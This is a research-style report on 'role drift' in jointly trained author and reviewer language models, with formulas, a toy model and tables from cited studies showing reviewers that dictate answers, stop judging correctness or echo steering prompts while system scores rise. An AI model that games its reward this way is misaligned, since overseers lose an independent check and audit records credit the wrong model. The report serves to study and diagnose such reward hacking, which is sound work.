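# When a trained reviewer model becomes the author: role drift in jointly trained language model systems

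## The review loop, and the line between reviewing and writing

Large language models often work in pairs. One model writes an answer, a second comments on it, and the first revises. Developers use this arrangement for program code, mathematics, essays and research reports. Some also train the reviewing model by rewarding it when the revised answer is right. This training can go wrong because the reviewing model can earn the reward by writing the answer for the first model to copy. When that happens, the system's score holds steady or rises.

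In this report, the *author* is the model that writes and the *reviewer* is the model that reviews. Research papers also call the author a generator, actor, solver or student, and the reviewer a critic, evaluator or verifier. Much of the relevant evidence is about related roles, such as planners that split a task into parts and tutors that coach a student model, and may not apply to reviewers.

### One pass through the loop

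One pass of the review loop produces three texts from a task. In the notation of *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), the author reads the task, x, and writes a draft, y0. The reviewer reads x and y0 and writes a critique, c. The author then reads all three and writes a revision, y1. The user normally receives only y1, so whatever the critique contributed reaches the user as the author's work.

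Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, built this loop for programming problems. Their author model gets the problem as a user message and drafts a program. The reviewer gets the problem and the program, with instructions to return an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The critique then goes to the author model as the next user message, which gives it some authority, since chat models learn to do what user messages ask. The loop can run for several rounds and stops once the verdict is "correct".

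### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. This process doesn't require examples of good outputs.

A *terminal reward* depends only on the system's final output. Xie and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise, without scoring the critique itself.

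Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, turns such rewards into a training signal by comparison. For one task and one draft, the reviewer writes a group of critiques and the author revises the draft once under each of them. Each critique then gets the score

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where r_i is the reward of the revision that followed critique i. Xie and colleagues used groups of eight. Suppose three of the eight critiques lead to a working program. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so those three critiques score about +1.3 and the other five about −0.8. The algorithm makes critiques like the first three more likely and critiques like the other five less likely. If all eight revisions succeed, or all eight fail, every score is zero and the reviewer learns nothing from that draft.

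Xie and colleagues trained only the reviewer and kept the author *frozen*, meaning that its parameters never changed. In *joint training* both models learn, at once or in turns. Kim and colleagues train them in turns, holding the author fixed while GRPO updates the reviewer, then training the author to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts. Their reward comes from a judge model that reads the task, draft, critique and revision together, so it is not a terminal reward. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, train both roles at once and give both the same reward. They point out that this reward indicates whether the final answer is correct, but not which role produced it.

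The author and reviewer can even be the same model. With *shared weights*, one set of parameters is used for several roles, and only the prompt distinguishes them. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) describes this as a predominant approach in systems of several language models, and *SAGE* (2026) jointly updates one backbone model in four roles, including a critic. Zeng and colleagues compare shared weights with a separate adapter for each role, which is a small set of trainable parameters added to a frozen base model.

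The word "critic" has another meaning in actor-critic learning, an older family of methods. There, the critic outputs a single number, an estimate of how much reward to expect. The number contains no text to copy, so the problem described here cannot arise from it. Xie and colleagues used both kinds of critic when they first trained their text-writing reviewer with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second network to predict how much reward a critique will bring. The predictions were unstable, so they switched to GRPO, which needs no such network.

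### Five critiques of one wrong answer

Take a short problem. A coat costs 200 euros. The shop raises the price by 10 per cent and later cuts the new price by 10 per cent. What does the coat cost now? The author's draft runs: "Ten per cent of 200 is 20, so the price rises to 220. Then it falls by 20, so the coat costs 200." The right answer is 198, because the cut takes 10 per cent of 220. A reviewer could respond in any of these ways:

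| Kind of critique | Text | Work left to the author |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "The answer is wrong." | Find the error, understand it, correct it |
| Location | "The error is in the second step." | Understand the error, correct it |
| Explanation | "The second step uses 10 per cent of the old price. The cut applies to the raised price." | Redo the step |
| Proposed repair | "In the second step, take 10 per cent of 220 and subtract it from 220." | Arithmetic |
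| Full answer | "220 − 22 = 198. The coat costs 198 euros." | Copying |

Each critique in the table does a little more of the author's work than the one above it. Few people would dispute that the bare verdict is reviewing and the full answer is writing, but no point in the table clearly separates the two. A critique is *dictation* when it gives the author content to copy.

Tutoring research tends to draw the line between the explanation and the proposed repair. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) train tutor models under a rule against handing over the solution. A judge model rejects a dialogue if the tutor states the answer before the student has reached it, or lays out the whole path and leaves only arithmetic, even if the tutor phrases the hint as a question. The tutor may name a method once the student has made an attempt, which in a review loop the author always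 has. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of tutor models, also counts disguised answers as leaks, so for the problem 2 × 12 a tutor may give a directional hint but may not offer "20 + 4". By that standard, "220 − 22" gives away 198.

These rules suit tutors, whose students are supposed to learn something. Human reviewers, however, often propose repairs without anyone thinking that they have taken over the text. Proposed repairs are better treated as a grey zone between reviewing and writing, and trained reviewers do make them. Xie and colleagues instructed their reviewer in its prompt, "Do NOT provide direct solutions." One of their sample critiques concerns a problem about numbers arranged in a circle. The input shows only whether the numbers in each neighbouring pair are equal, and the program must decide whether any set of numbers fits. The critique contains no code, but it supplies the algorithm,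 and choosing the algorithm can be most of the work of solving a competitive programming problem. It names a suitable data structure and explains in numbered points how to group the positions marked equal, what to check for the positions marked unequal, and what to conclude.

Testing whether the revision would still be right without the words in the critique that give away the answer is more useful than drawing a fixed line between reviewing and writing. The first three critiques of the coat problem contain no such words, so they pass unchanged. The critique that gives the full answer would lose nearly all its words. If the author still reaches 198 without them, it didn't need to be told the answer, but if it returns to 200, the reviewer wrote the answer.

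The test has two weak points. The first is the choice of words to remove. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, in which a filter replaces the correct final answer in a feedback message with "[masked]" but leaves the intermediate steps in place. Applied to the coat problem, this filter would produce "220 − 22 = [masked]", which any competent model can complete. A stricter filter would also remove the subtraction, and the proposed repair might then fail where it had passed before. A result from this test therefore means little without a description of what the experimenters removed.

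The other weak point is that authors often improve without help. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, gave models up to ten attempts at olympiad-level mathematics problems. Between the first attempt and the tenth, accuracy rose by an average of 36.9 percentage points with feedback from the best available teacher model, and by 20.7 points with no feedback. So if a revision still succeeds after the answer is removed from the critique, the rest of the critique may not have helped either, and the test needs a retry without feedback for comparison. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes three useful comparisons of this kind: the critique without the reference answer, the reference answer without the critique, and a generic message that the solution contains errors and needs redoing.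 Comparing the answer alone with the full critique shows whether the reviewing added anything beyond the answer.

Leaked answers can also distort what researchers conclude about good feedback. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) analyzes how learners revised their answers, both including and excluding the feedback that gave answers away. The main result held when that feedback was excluded, but differences for two features of the feedback, keywords and coverage, lost statistical significance.

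### Role drift and similar failures

One dictated answer is weak evidence about the effects of training. Cupiał and colleagues note that small models are prone to leaking a solution by accident when they have it in front of them, and those models had not been trained in the loop. *Role drift* happens when, during training, a model stops doing its assigned job while the system's score holds or rises. The term comes from *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026), which also proposes a penalty against it. The paper did not study a reviewer. It studied a planner that should split a question into sub-questions but put the answers in them, and a reader that should answer from retrieved documents but came to rely on its memory. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), who train critic models, describe the corresponding risk for reviewers in *Training Advisors for LLM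 Agents from Task Outcomes*. They warn, without presenting it as a measured result, that on short tasks without tools an optimal critic may learn to solve the task itself and tell the other model to copy.

The condition about the score separates role drift, which the score does not reveal, from ordinary training failures. In an experiment in *CoVerRL* (2026), a verifier began rejecting every solution it received. It had stopped doing its job, but this was not role drift, because the system's final accuracy fell from around 0.45 to nearly zero and anyone watching the score would have noticed.

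A flattering reviewer approves a bad draft, so y1 comes out much like y0 and the error reaches the user. This is the opposite of the dictating reviewer's failure, which is to find the error and then replace the work. Flattery can also arise without any training in the loop. Cao and colleagues group it with other failures that appear while a model is in use, citing earlier findings that models abandon correct answers under conversational pressure.

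Two models collude when they coordinate to defeat a check, as when a reviewer knowingly passes faulty work because the author is a copy of itself. Role drift requires no coordination. When the author is frozen, only the reviewer changes, and the terminal reward is enough to change it. Two models trained jointly could settle into habits that look like an agreement from outside, but even then the reward explains the habits without any shared aim.

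Persona slippage is easier to distinguish from role drift. In a long conversation, a model told to play a strict examiner may gradually turn into a helpful friend. A fresh conversation restores the examiner because the model's parameters have not changed. When a reviewer drifts in training, its parameters do change, so it will dictate even in the first critique of a new conversation.

### Why designers separate the roles

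Which model wrote an answer can matter even when the answer is right, because designers separate the writer from the reviewer for several purposes, and a right answer serves only some of them.

Designers add a reviewer to get a second opinion, because models are poor at correcting themselves. In the mathematics experiment of Cupiał and colleagues, models that wrote their own feedback reached 48.6 per cent after ten attempts, against 43.9 per cent with no feedback and 60.5 per cent with feedback from the best outside teacher. The last figure is somewhat inflated, since the researchers picked the strongest teacher for each student after seeing the results. When the reviewer writes the answer itself, nobody has reviewed that answer, which is a problem if the reviewer is meant to provide independent oversight.

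Developers divide work between models largely to reduce cost. Cao and colleagues describe the usual arrangement of a planner and its solvers, in which a capable model directs and cheaper models carry out the parts, possibly in parallel. If the planner puts the answers into its sub-questions, the solvers have nothing left to do. Similarly, a developer who pays for a strong author and a small reviewer expects the author to do the difficult work, but a reviewer that dictates answers replaces the author's with its own weaker ones.

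The loop also leaves a record. Someone who reads y0, c and y1 in order can see what the author got wrong, which model noticed the error and which corrected it, and can trace a bad answer to the step that caused it. Cao and colleagues make this point about planners, whose sub-questions should let an auditor follow the reasoning step by step. After role drift, the record keeps the same labels, but an auditor who trusts them will credit the author with an answer the reviewer wrote and assume that a second model checked it, when none did.

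## Why the reward favours a reviewer that supplies the answer

Training on revision success raises one number, the probability that the revised answer is right. Xie and colleagues write this objective as a sum over every critique the reviewer might write and every revision the author might make. In the notation of the review loop it is

J(θ) = E [ Σ_c Q_θ(c | x, y0) · Σ_y1 π(y1 | x, y0, c) · R(y1) ]

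θ is the reviewer's parameters, and E is the average over problems x and drafts y0. Q_θ(c | x, y0) is the probability that the reviewer writes critique c, and π(y1 | x, y0, c) is the probability that the author then writes revision y1. R(y1) is 1 if the revision is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The critique c appears twice in this formula, as something the reviewer might write and as something the author reads, but not in R. The expected reward for a critique is therefore the probability that the author gets the answer right after reading it. The formula has no term for whether c finds an error, explains one or mentions the draft. In the coat problem, if the author reliably copies what it reads, "The coat costs 198 euros" earns as much expected reward as any critique can.

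Taking the draft into account doesn't change this. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a general reward that could depend on the task, the draft, the critique and the revision, then tries three specific ones. The first is the revision's score, R(y1). The second is the improvement over the draft, R(y1) − R(y0). The third gives 1 for repairing a wrong draft, 0.2 for keeping a right draft right, and 0 for a wrong revision. All three leave out the critique. Under GRPO, the first two are equivalent, because the method compares critiques of the same draft, so R(y0) is the same for the whole group and cancels. *ReCrit* (2026), which trains models to answer scientific questions under criticism, describes a related problem, that a reward on the final answer gives the same score to a model that was right all along and one that corrected a mistake.

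One term in the full training objective could discourage the reviewer from dictating answers. Xie and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the reviewer's outputs move away from those of a fixed reference model. If the reference model rarely dictates answers, dictating them increases the penalty. But the penalty applies equally to changes that make the reviewer better at reviewing, and its weight was only 0.001.

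### Why the prompt is only a starting point

The reviewer's prompt may forbid it from giving solutions, as the prompt used by Xie and colleagues did. This instruction affects what the reviewer writes at the start of training. But training changes how the model responds to the prompt, and a critique that breaks the rule earns the same reward as one that follows it, as long as the revision succeeds.

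Cao and colleagues prompted their planner not to write answers from the source passages into its sub-questions, and included an example of the mistake. Before any reinforcement learning, 13 per cent of sub-questions contained the answer under this prompt, compared with 21 per cent under a neutral one. The share then rose during training, although the prompt stayed the same. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) reports that tutors also often stated solutions they had been prompted to withhold when the reward counted only the student's success or penalized leaks only lightly.

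A prompted reviewer may dictate very rarely at first. Cupiał and colleagues instructed teachers not to reveal the answer and had a judge model check their feedback. The judge found leaks in no more than 5 per cent of messages, even though some of the teachers had seen the answer. But a rate of 5 per cent is high enough for GRPO to reinforce dictation, because about a third of the reviewer's groups of eight will contain at least one dictating critique (1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 0.34). If the problem is hard and the dictating critique leads to a right answer while the seven genuine critiques fail, the dictating critique scores about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. In a group where half the critiques succeed, each success scores only +1. Training therefore reinforces dictation most strongly on the problems where reviewing doesn't work.

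### A toy model

Whether dictation pays overall depends on how often it works compared with reviewing. The following toy model is this report's own, and its numbers are illustrative. It has four quantities:

- d, the share of critiques that dictate an answer
- k, the share of problems the reviewer can solve itself
- q, the probability that the author copies an answer it receives
- r, the probability that the author succeeds after a genuine critique

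A dictated answer earns the reward if it is right and the author copies it, which happens with probability kq. The expected reward is

J = d·k·q + (1 − d)·r

Differentiating with respect to d gives kq − r, the gain from more dictation, and differentiating with respect to q gives dk, the gain from more copying.

Suppose the reviewer solves 60 per cent of problems (k = 0.6) and genuine critiques succeed 35 per cent of the time (r = 0.35). If the author copies half of the answers it receives (q = 0.5), dictation succeeds 30 per cent of the time, less often than critique. If the author copies 70 per cent, dictation succeeds 42 per cent of the time, more often than critique. The two strategies break even at q = r/k, or about 0.58.

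*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie et al., 2026) reports a similar comparison, using a reviewer that was prompted but not trained. A coding agent based on Qwen3-32B tried to fix 500 real software issues, and Claude Opus 4.6 commented on its work every few steps. Alone, the agent resolved 8.8 per cent of the issues. It resolved 26.8 per cent when the reviewer gave only high-level advice, and 40.6 per cent when the reviewer could also give details such as exact commands. With detailed comments, the agent copied more than 30 per cent of the lines in its final patch directly from the reviewer in 23 of 50 sampled issues, compared with 1 of 50 with high-level advice. The detailed comments also contained some guidance, so 40.6 per cent is not a clean estimate of kq, but a reward for resolved issues would clearly have favoured them.

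The result reversed with a weak reviewer. Gandhi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the comments of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent resolved 12.6 per cent of issues with a reviewer trained on the detailed comments and 13.8 per cent with one trained on the high-level comments. The difference is small, but a lower k would produce a difference in this direction.

### How dictating and copying reinforce each other

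If the author is frozen, q cannot change. In the toy model with q = 0.5, training a reviewer against a frozen author gradually eliminates dictation, because dictation earns less reward.

Joint training can reverse this result. The author's gain from copying, dk, is positive whenever the reviewer dictates at all, so the author learns to copy more even while dictation still lowers the reviewer's reward. Once q passes 0.58, dictation raises the reviewer's reward, so the reviewer dictates more, which increases the author's gain from copying.

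To see the timing, the model needs a rule for learning. A simple one lets d change at the rate d(1 − d)(kq − r) and q at the rate q(1 − q)dk. The factors d(1 − d) and q(1 − q) make change slow when a behaviour is very rare, since training can only reinforce what the models actually do, and slow again when it is nearly universal. Starting from 5 per cent dictation and 50 per cent copying, the run goes as follows:

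| Share of the run completed | Author copies (q) | Reviewer dictates (d) | System's score (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 5.0% | 34.8% |
| 23% | 58% | 3.7% | 35.0% |
| 46% | 66% | 5.0% | 35.2% |
| 63% | 75% | 10% | 36.0% |
| 85% | 96% | 50% | 46.2% |
| 100% | over 99% | 90% | 57.5% |

For almost half the run, the reviewer dictates no more than it did at the start. The author changes during this period, but someone who tracked only the critiques would see nothing wrong. Dictation then climbs from 10 to 90 per cent in little more than a third of the run. The score rises throughout, so the takeover looks like a breakthrough in training.

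The outcome also depends on how often the reviewer dictates at the start of training. If it does so in only 1 per cent of critiques, dictation dies out before the author copies often enough for it to raise the reward. Two runs with nearly identical models could therefore end differently, with the reviewer supplying the answer in one and the author in the other.

Real systems can change gradually as well as suddenly. Cao and colleagues found that their planner abruptly began planting more answers, while their reader drifted gradually. A toy game in *MAPoRL* (2025) gives some support to the contrast between frozen and learning partners, although it concerns collaboration in general. An agent that learned against a fixed partner tended to avoid collaborating, even when the partner collaborated 70 per cent of the time. Two agents that adapted to each other collaborated far more.

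Full joint training on one shared reward is still unusual. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), which uses it, most methods either train a planner and freeze the models that carry out its plans, or estimate how much each model contributed. Freezing the author removes the feedback loop, but dictating the answer still raises the reward if the author already copies often enough.

### Where the toy model is too simple

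The toy model holds r fixed, but training can make the reviewer better at reviewing. If r rose from 0.35 to 0.5, the break-even point would move from 0.58 to 0.83, and dictating to an author that copied 70 per cent of answers would no longer be worthwhile. The outcome can therefore depend on whether the reviewer learns to review before the author learns to copy.

*Stronger-MAS* offers some evidence that joint training can strengthen a division of labour. The accuracy of two jointly trained agents fell from 96 per cent to 6 per cent when the researchers swapped their trained models, so each had clearly specialized. But the swap does not show whether the agents were doing the jobs their designers assigned, because a reviewer that dictates the answer and an author that copies it have also specialized, and might fail a swap just as badly.

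Dictation can also be the better strategy on some problems when it is worse on average, because a reviewer can dictate on the problems it can solve and review the rest. Suppose it solves 90 per cent of one half of the problems and 30 per cent of the other half, so that k is still 0.6 on average, and the author copies half of the answers it receives. Dictation then succeeds 45 per cent of the time on the easier half and 15 per cent on the harder half. If r is 0.35 on both halves, dictation does better than reviewing on the easier half, although its overall success rate is only 30 per cent.

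The model also counts every answer that the author doesn't copy as a failure, although the author might still solve the problem itself. If it did so 20 per cent of the time, dictation would succeed 40 per cent of the time at q = 0.5 and would already beat reviewing. A discerning author would copy mostly right answers, which would also increase the reward for dictation but leave the author doing some real checking. Finally, d treats dictation as all or nothing, while real critiques can move towards it gradually by proposing repairs, which fall between reviewing and dictation.

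### What raises the risk

The danger is greatest when the reviewer is much better than the author at solving problems, since this raises k without necessarily raising r. Cao and colleagues paired a capable planner with a much weaker solver for this reason. Dictating the answer increases the reward most for a reviewer that solves well but explains badly, and good solvers are not always good teachers. When Cupiał and colleagues compared pairs of teachers working with the same student, the teacher that was weaker at solving problems got better results in 29 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

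A compliant author raises q. Some training methods build in compliance. Xi and colleagues, for example, trained an author to refine its answers "faithfully" according to critiques before they trained their reviewer. This helps because a reviewer gets no useful signal from an author that ignores it, but an author that follows every critique will also copy every answer the reviewer supplies. Authors differ greatly in how they use feedback. In experiments by Cupiał and colleagues, the identity of the student explained 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in improvement between student-teacher pairs, and the identity of the teacher explained at most 12 per cent. A reviewer trained safely with one author might therefore face a different incentive with another.

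A reviewer can only dictate an answer that it can work out or look up, so its access to information also matters. It usually has to see the whole problem. Giving it a reference answer as well brings k close to 1, which in the toy model lowers the break-even copying rate from 0.58 to 0.35. Designers still have reasons to supply one. Cupiał and colleagues report that giving teachers the final answer to a set of language puzzles raised students' accuracy after ten attempts from 19.5 to 46.3 per cent, but they warn that such answers can leak into the feedback. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) takes an intermediate approach. Its critic sees the task, the other model's attempts and the official score, but is prompted to give only one or two high-level suggestions.

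The form of a review limits how much of the answer it can pass on, and free-text critiques can pass on the most. Xie and colleagues allowed critiques of up to 768 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and solutions of up to 1,024, so many complete programs would fit inside a critique. A reviewer that can return only "correct" or "incorrect" cannot supply a program, but it can still supply the answer to a yes-or-no question, because rejecting one answer reveals the other.

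### Why a perfect answer checker does not help

Developers often prefer *verifiable rewards*, which come from an exact check such as running a program's tests, to scores from a judge model. An exact check prevents a model from earning reward with a wrong answer that looks right, but it does not prevent role drift, because the answer that a dictating reviewer supplies can be correct. Cao and colleagues give this as the reason role drift persists under verifiable rewards in systems of several models. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, for example, trained tutors whose main reward compared the student's answers with a known numerical solution, and giving that solution away was an effective way to earn the reward.

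In the toy model, a checker that accepted some wrong answers would raise the effective value of k, because the reviewer could also be rewarded for supplying those answers. A perfect checker removes this extra reward, but the reviewer still receives kq for supplying right answers.

Role drift is a form of *reward hacking* if the designer wanted an independent review and not just right answers. In reward hacking, a model exploits a gap between the reward and what the designer wanted. Developers can usually narrow this gap with better checks. For example, if a program passes its tests without solving the problem, they can add tests. But when a reviewer dictates a right answer, testing that answer won't reveal the drift, because the answer is correct.

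Cao and colleagues also connect role drift to *underspecification*, the finding that models with different internal mechanisms can earn the same score. This explains why the reward permits dictation, but not why training would move towards it. In the toy model, that happens only if kq is greater than r.

When kq equals r, the reward favours neither strategy. Macina and colleagues studied a similar case with tutors. They tested each student on a new problem and hid everything the tutor had said, so handing over a solution brought no advantage. Tutors handed over solutions in 31 per cent of dialogues when trained with a penalty for doing so, and in 61 per cent when trained without that penalty or the one for factual errors, but the two groups' students improved by almost the same amount. The comparison rests on one training run per version of a small model. Macina and colleagues conclude that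 "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned", which suggests that a reviewer that already dictates answers may continue even after the reward for doing so is gone.

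## What reviewers trained on revision success have learned

Researchers have trained several reviewers on whether revisions succeed, with different results. The clearest case of a reviewer dictating answers comes from the smallest models that Zeng and colleagues trained. With these models, review turned a wrong first attempt into a right final answer on 408 mathematics problems, and on 344 of these the reviewer stated the right answer before the author did. Their largest reviewers rarely did this, but mostly stopped judging whether answers were right. Two other studies, one on programming and one on question answering, did not count how often the reviewer supplied the answer, so their evidence is less direct.

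### Better revisions without better judging

Xie and colleagues trained their reviewer, a programming model with 32 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate critiques that it had written with access to the results of running the draft. In the second, it learned from the success of the revisions. The author was a frozen copy of the same original model, and without any critique it solved 7.88 per cent of the problems in CodeContests, a benchmark of competitive programming. One critique and one revision changed that as follows:

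| Reviewer | Problems solved | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts broken | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 61.19 |
| After imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 68.55 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 69.10 |

Repairs and breakages are shares of all problems. Judging accuracy is macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect programs.

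The first stage made the reviewer a better judge, but the author solved no more problems than it had with the untrained reviewer. The second stage raised the author's success rate by 3.40 points but the reviewer's judging accuracy by only about half a point.

This could be a sign of dictation, since a reviewer that supplies solutions can improve the revisions without judging the drafts any better. Almost two-thirds of the second stage's gain came from breaking fewer correct drafts, and the rest came from repairing more wrong ones. A reviewer that had learned to make fewer harmful suggestions would produce this pattern, but so could one that dictates, because the revision still passes if the reviewer wrongly rejects a correct program and then supplies a sound algorithm.

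The reviewer could still judge answers after training. On JudgeBench, which covers subjects including general knowledge and mathematics, it picked the better of two answers 64.3 per cent of the time. Other researchers have found that rewarding successful revisions is not enough to train a good reviewer. Xi and colleagues report that one such reward produced an overly cautious reviewer that encouraged the author to keep its answers. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards its reviewer for judging accuracy as well as for successful revisions.

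Reviewers became much worse at judging in some of Zeng and colleagues' joint training experiments. They used models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and tested them on 1,412 mathematics problems. The author model had up to three attempts at each problem, with a limit of 5,120 tokens per attempt, and stopped early if the reviewer's verdict was "correct". The trained reviewers rejected nearly all attempts that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. When the two roles had separate adapters, the reviewers also accepted most finished answers, whether right or wrong.

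The change was largest at 4 billion parameters. The untrained reviewer rejected 464 of 692 finished wrong answers (67 per cent). After 90 training steps with separate adapters, it rejected 15 per cent of 227 such answers. By step 220 it rejected 1 of 11, though that sample is too small to show much on its own. Meanwhile, the system's accuracy rose from 48.2 to 75.2 per cent. This reviewer had drifted, because it had mostly stopped doing its assigned job while accuracy rose, but it had not become an author.

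The reviewer with 1.7 billion parameters is a weaker example because it rarely rejected finished wrong answers even before training, when it rejected 22 of 987. At the last checkpoint it rejected 2 of 99. Its rejection rate rose to 29 per cent partway through training before falling again. Some of that fall may have happened because the remaining mistakes were harder to spot, since the author model had learned to finish an attempt mainly when it was likely to be right.

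With shared weights, the largest reviewer failed differently. At the last checkpoint it rejected 58 per cent of finished wrong answers and 57 per cent of finished right ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether a finished answer was right. The untrained reviewer had rejected 67 per cent of the wrong answers and 21 per cent of the right ones.

The reward helps explain why judging declined. In the untrained system with 4 billion parameters, retries corrected 41 finished wrong answers but made 37 right ones wrong, a net gain of four problems out of 1,412. Sending back unfinished attempts helped far more. In the trained system with separate adapters, the author eventually solved 503 of the 838 problems on which its first attempt had run out of tokens. A reviewer could get most of the available reward by checking whether the author had finished, which takes much less skill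 than checking whether the answer was right.

### How much of the answer the critiques contained

Zeng and colleagues also measured answer leakage directly. They took the problems on which the author's first attempt was wrong and its final answer right, and counted how often the reviewer had stated the right answer first. Before training this happened on none of the four problems that the two smaller systems repaired between them, and on 2 of the 46 that the largest repaired. After training it was common at the two smaller sizes:

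| Parameters | Weights | Early in training | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Separate adapters | 29 of 116 (25%) | 344 of 408 (84%) |
| 0.6 billion | Shared | 0 of 20 (0%) | 109 of 172 (63%) |
| 1.7 billion | Separate adapters | 18 of 105 (17%) | 73 of 214 (34%) |
| 1.7 billion | Shared | 9 of 48 (19%) | 138 of 219 (63%) |
| 4 billion | Separate adapters | 4 of 85 (5%) | 34 of 503 (7%) |
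| 4 billion | Shared | 0 of 59 (0%) | 12 of 111 (11%) |

"Early" means the first checkpoint after the start that Zeng and colleagues examined in this way, between steps 90 and 160.

Results from the smallest system with separate adapters are direct evidence that joint training on a terminal reward can produce a reviewer that supplies answers. The author solved 139 problems at the first attempt and 408 more after review. In 63 per cent of all the system's successes, the reviewer had stated the answer first. Over the same training, the system's accuracy rose from about 11 to nearly 40 per cent.

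The count can understate or overstate how much of the author's work the reviewer does. It covers only final answers, so it misses critiques that dictate a method or an intermediate result. But most of the repaired attempts had been cut short by the token limit, and a reviewer that states the answer after reading an almost complete derivation has done less of the author's work than one that solves the problem from the start. Zeng and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the differences between shared and separate weights could be due to chance. They published no such count for the programming tasks in the same study.

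The best evidence about what the programming reviewer of Xie and colleagues writes is three sample critiques, none of which contains code. The critique for the problem about numbers in a circle, described earlier, supplies an algorithm. Another is for a problem about counting the substrings of a string of zeros and ones that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The draft counts the two kinds separately and adds the totals, so it double-counts substrings that meet both conditions. The critique mentions this overlap, but instead of suggesting that the author subtract the duplicates, it tells the author to drop the method and check every substring with nested loops. The third critique, for a much easier problem, is ordinary reviewing. It explains that the function checks the wrong condition and restates the right one.

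Three samples are too few to establish how often the reviewer replaced the author's method. Xie and colleagues also measured the similarity between drafts and revisions on a scale from 0 to 1, after standardizing variable names. Similarity averaged 0.313 with the trained reviewer and 0.482 when the untrained model criticized its own work. The reviewer could have lowered similarity by supplying algorithms or just by advising the author to start again, which the first training stage had taught it to do whenever a draft was entirely wrong. Xie and colleagues did not report similarity after that stage, so the contribution of reinforcement learning is unknown. They also did not compare the revisions with the critiques, which would have been a better test of copying.

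The second measurement concerns speed. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, 16.61 per cent of programs revised with the trained reviewer's comments timed out, compared with 10.54 per cent of unrevised programs. Xie and colleagues attribute this to more comprehensive solutions. Another possibility, given the nested-loop critique, is that the reviewer recommended simple but slow methods and the author used them. If so, the reviewer's design choices were making the programs fail.

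In question answering, the training itself can teach a reviewer to argue for an answer. Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *ACC-Collab*, trained an author and a reviewer in turns, mostly on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The two models discuss a question over several rounds, and the reward for any message z is the chance that the discussion ends well from there:

r(z) = P(the author's final answer is right | the question, the discussion up to z)

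Estornell and colleagues estimated this by simulating one more round several times and averaging the author's accuracy. Like the reward on a revision, this estimate has no term for the quality of the criticism.

To get pairs of better and worse messages for training, they generated three messages at each point in a discussion. One was natural, one was prompted towards the right answer, and one was prompted towards a wrong answer. If the message prompted towards the right answer raised r by at least a set threshold over the natural one, training made the prompted message more likely and the natural one less likely. If the message prompted towards a wrong answer lowered r by at least that much, training favoured the natural message over it.

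Estornell and colleagues steered the reviewer by putting the right answer in its prompt and instructing it to explain why that answer was correct. They then selected the arguments that had most helped the author and gave them to the reviewer as examples, so it didn't have to discover by trial and error that it could dictate answers. At test time, the prompt no longer included the right answer, and the reviewer had to work it out.

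The effect is visible in their samples. In one, the author wrongly picks option A for a question about a psychology experiment on severe initiation rites. The untrained reviewer agrees and adds a supporting detail. The trained reviewer offers to "argue for the correct answer, B", quotes that option in full and gives two reasons for it. Its promise of "brief details" echoes the steering prompt. In another sample, the trained reviewer gives two reasons for option C. But when an author answers a biology question incorrectly, the trained reviewer agrees and adds arguments against two of the other options.

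Estornell and colleagues present the change as an improvement, because untrained reviewers were too agreeable to change the author's mind. This is fair, and a reviewer that disagrees has to give some reason. The questions they use, especially the yes-or-no ones, also make it hard to tell disagreement from dictation. But in the sample about initiation rites, the reviewer went further than it needed to, since it could have explained what was wrong with option A and left the author to choose among the rest.

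### Whether the author needed the answer

Authors often improve without help, so a reviewer may state an answer that the author would have found on the next attempt. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) addresses a similar problem in choosing critiques for training. Its method requires each critique to satisfy a rubric and be followed by a correct revision, since a correct revision could also follow a vague or irrelevant critique.

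Zeng and colleagues tested this by replacing the reviewer with a fixed rule that sent the author back, with a standard message to continue, whenever an attempt had run out of tokens. In the smallest system with separate adapters, accuracy fell from 39.5 to 34.3 per cent, a loss of 5.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 7.5). When the fixed rule triggered retries but the author still received the reviewer's text, accuracy was 37.4 per cent, so the text itself accounted for about three points.

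The reviewer's answers helped, but much less than you would expect from the leakage count. A loss of 5.2 points corresponds to about 73 problems, while the reviewer had stated the answer first on 344. The author would probably have solved most of those 344 with just another attempt. Being able to continue mattered far more than the critique, since the same author solved only 9.6 per cent of problems when it had to stop after one attempt.

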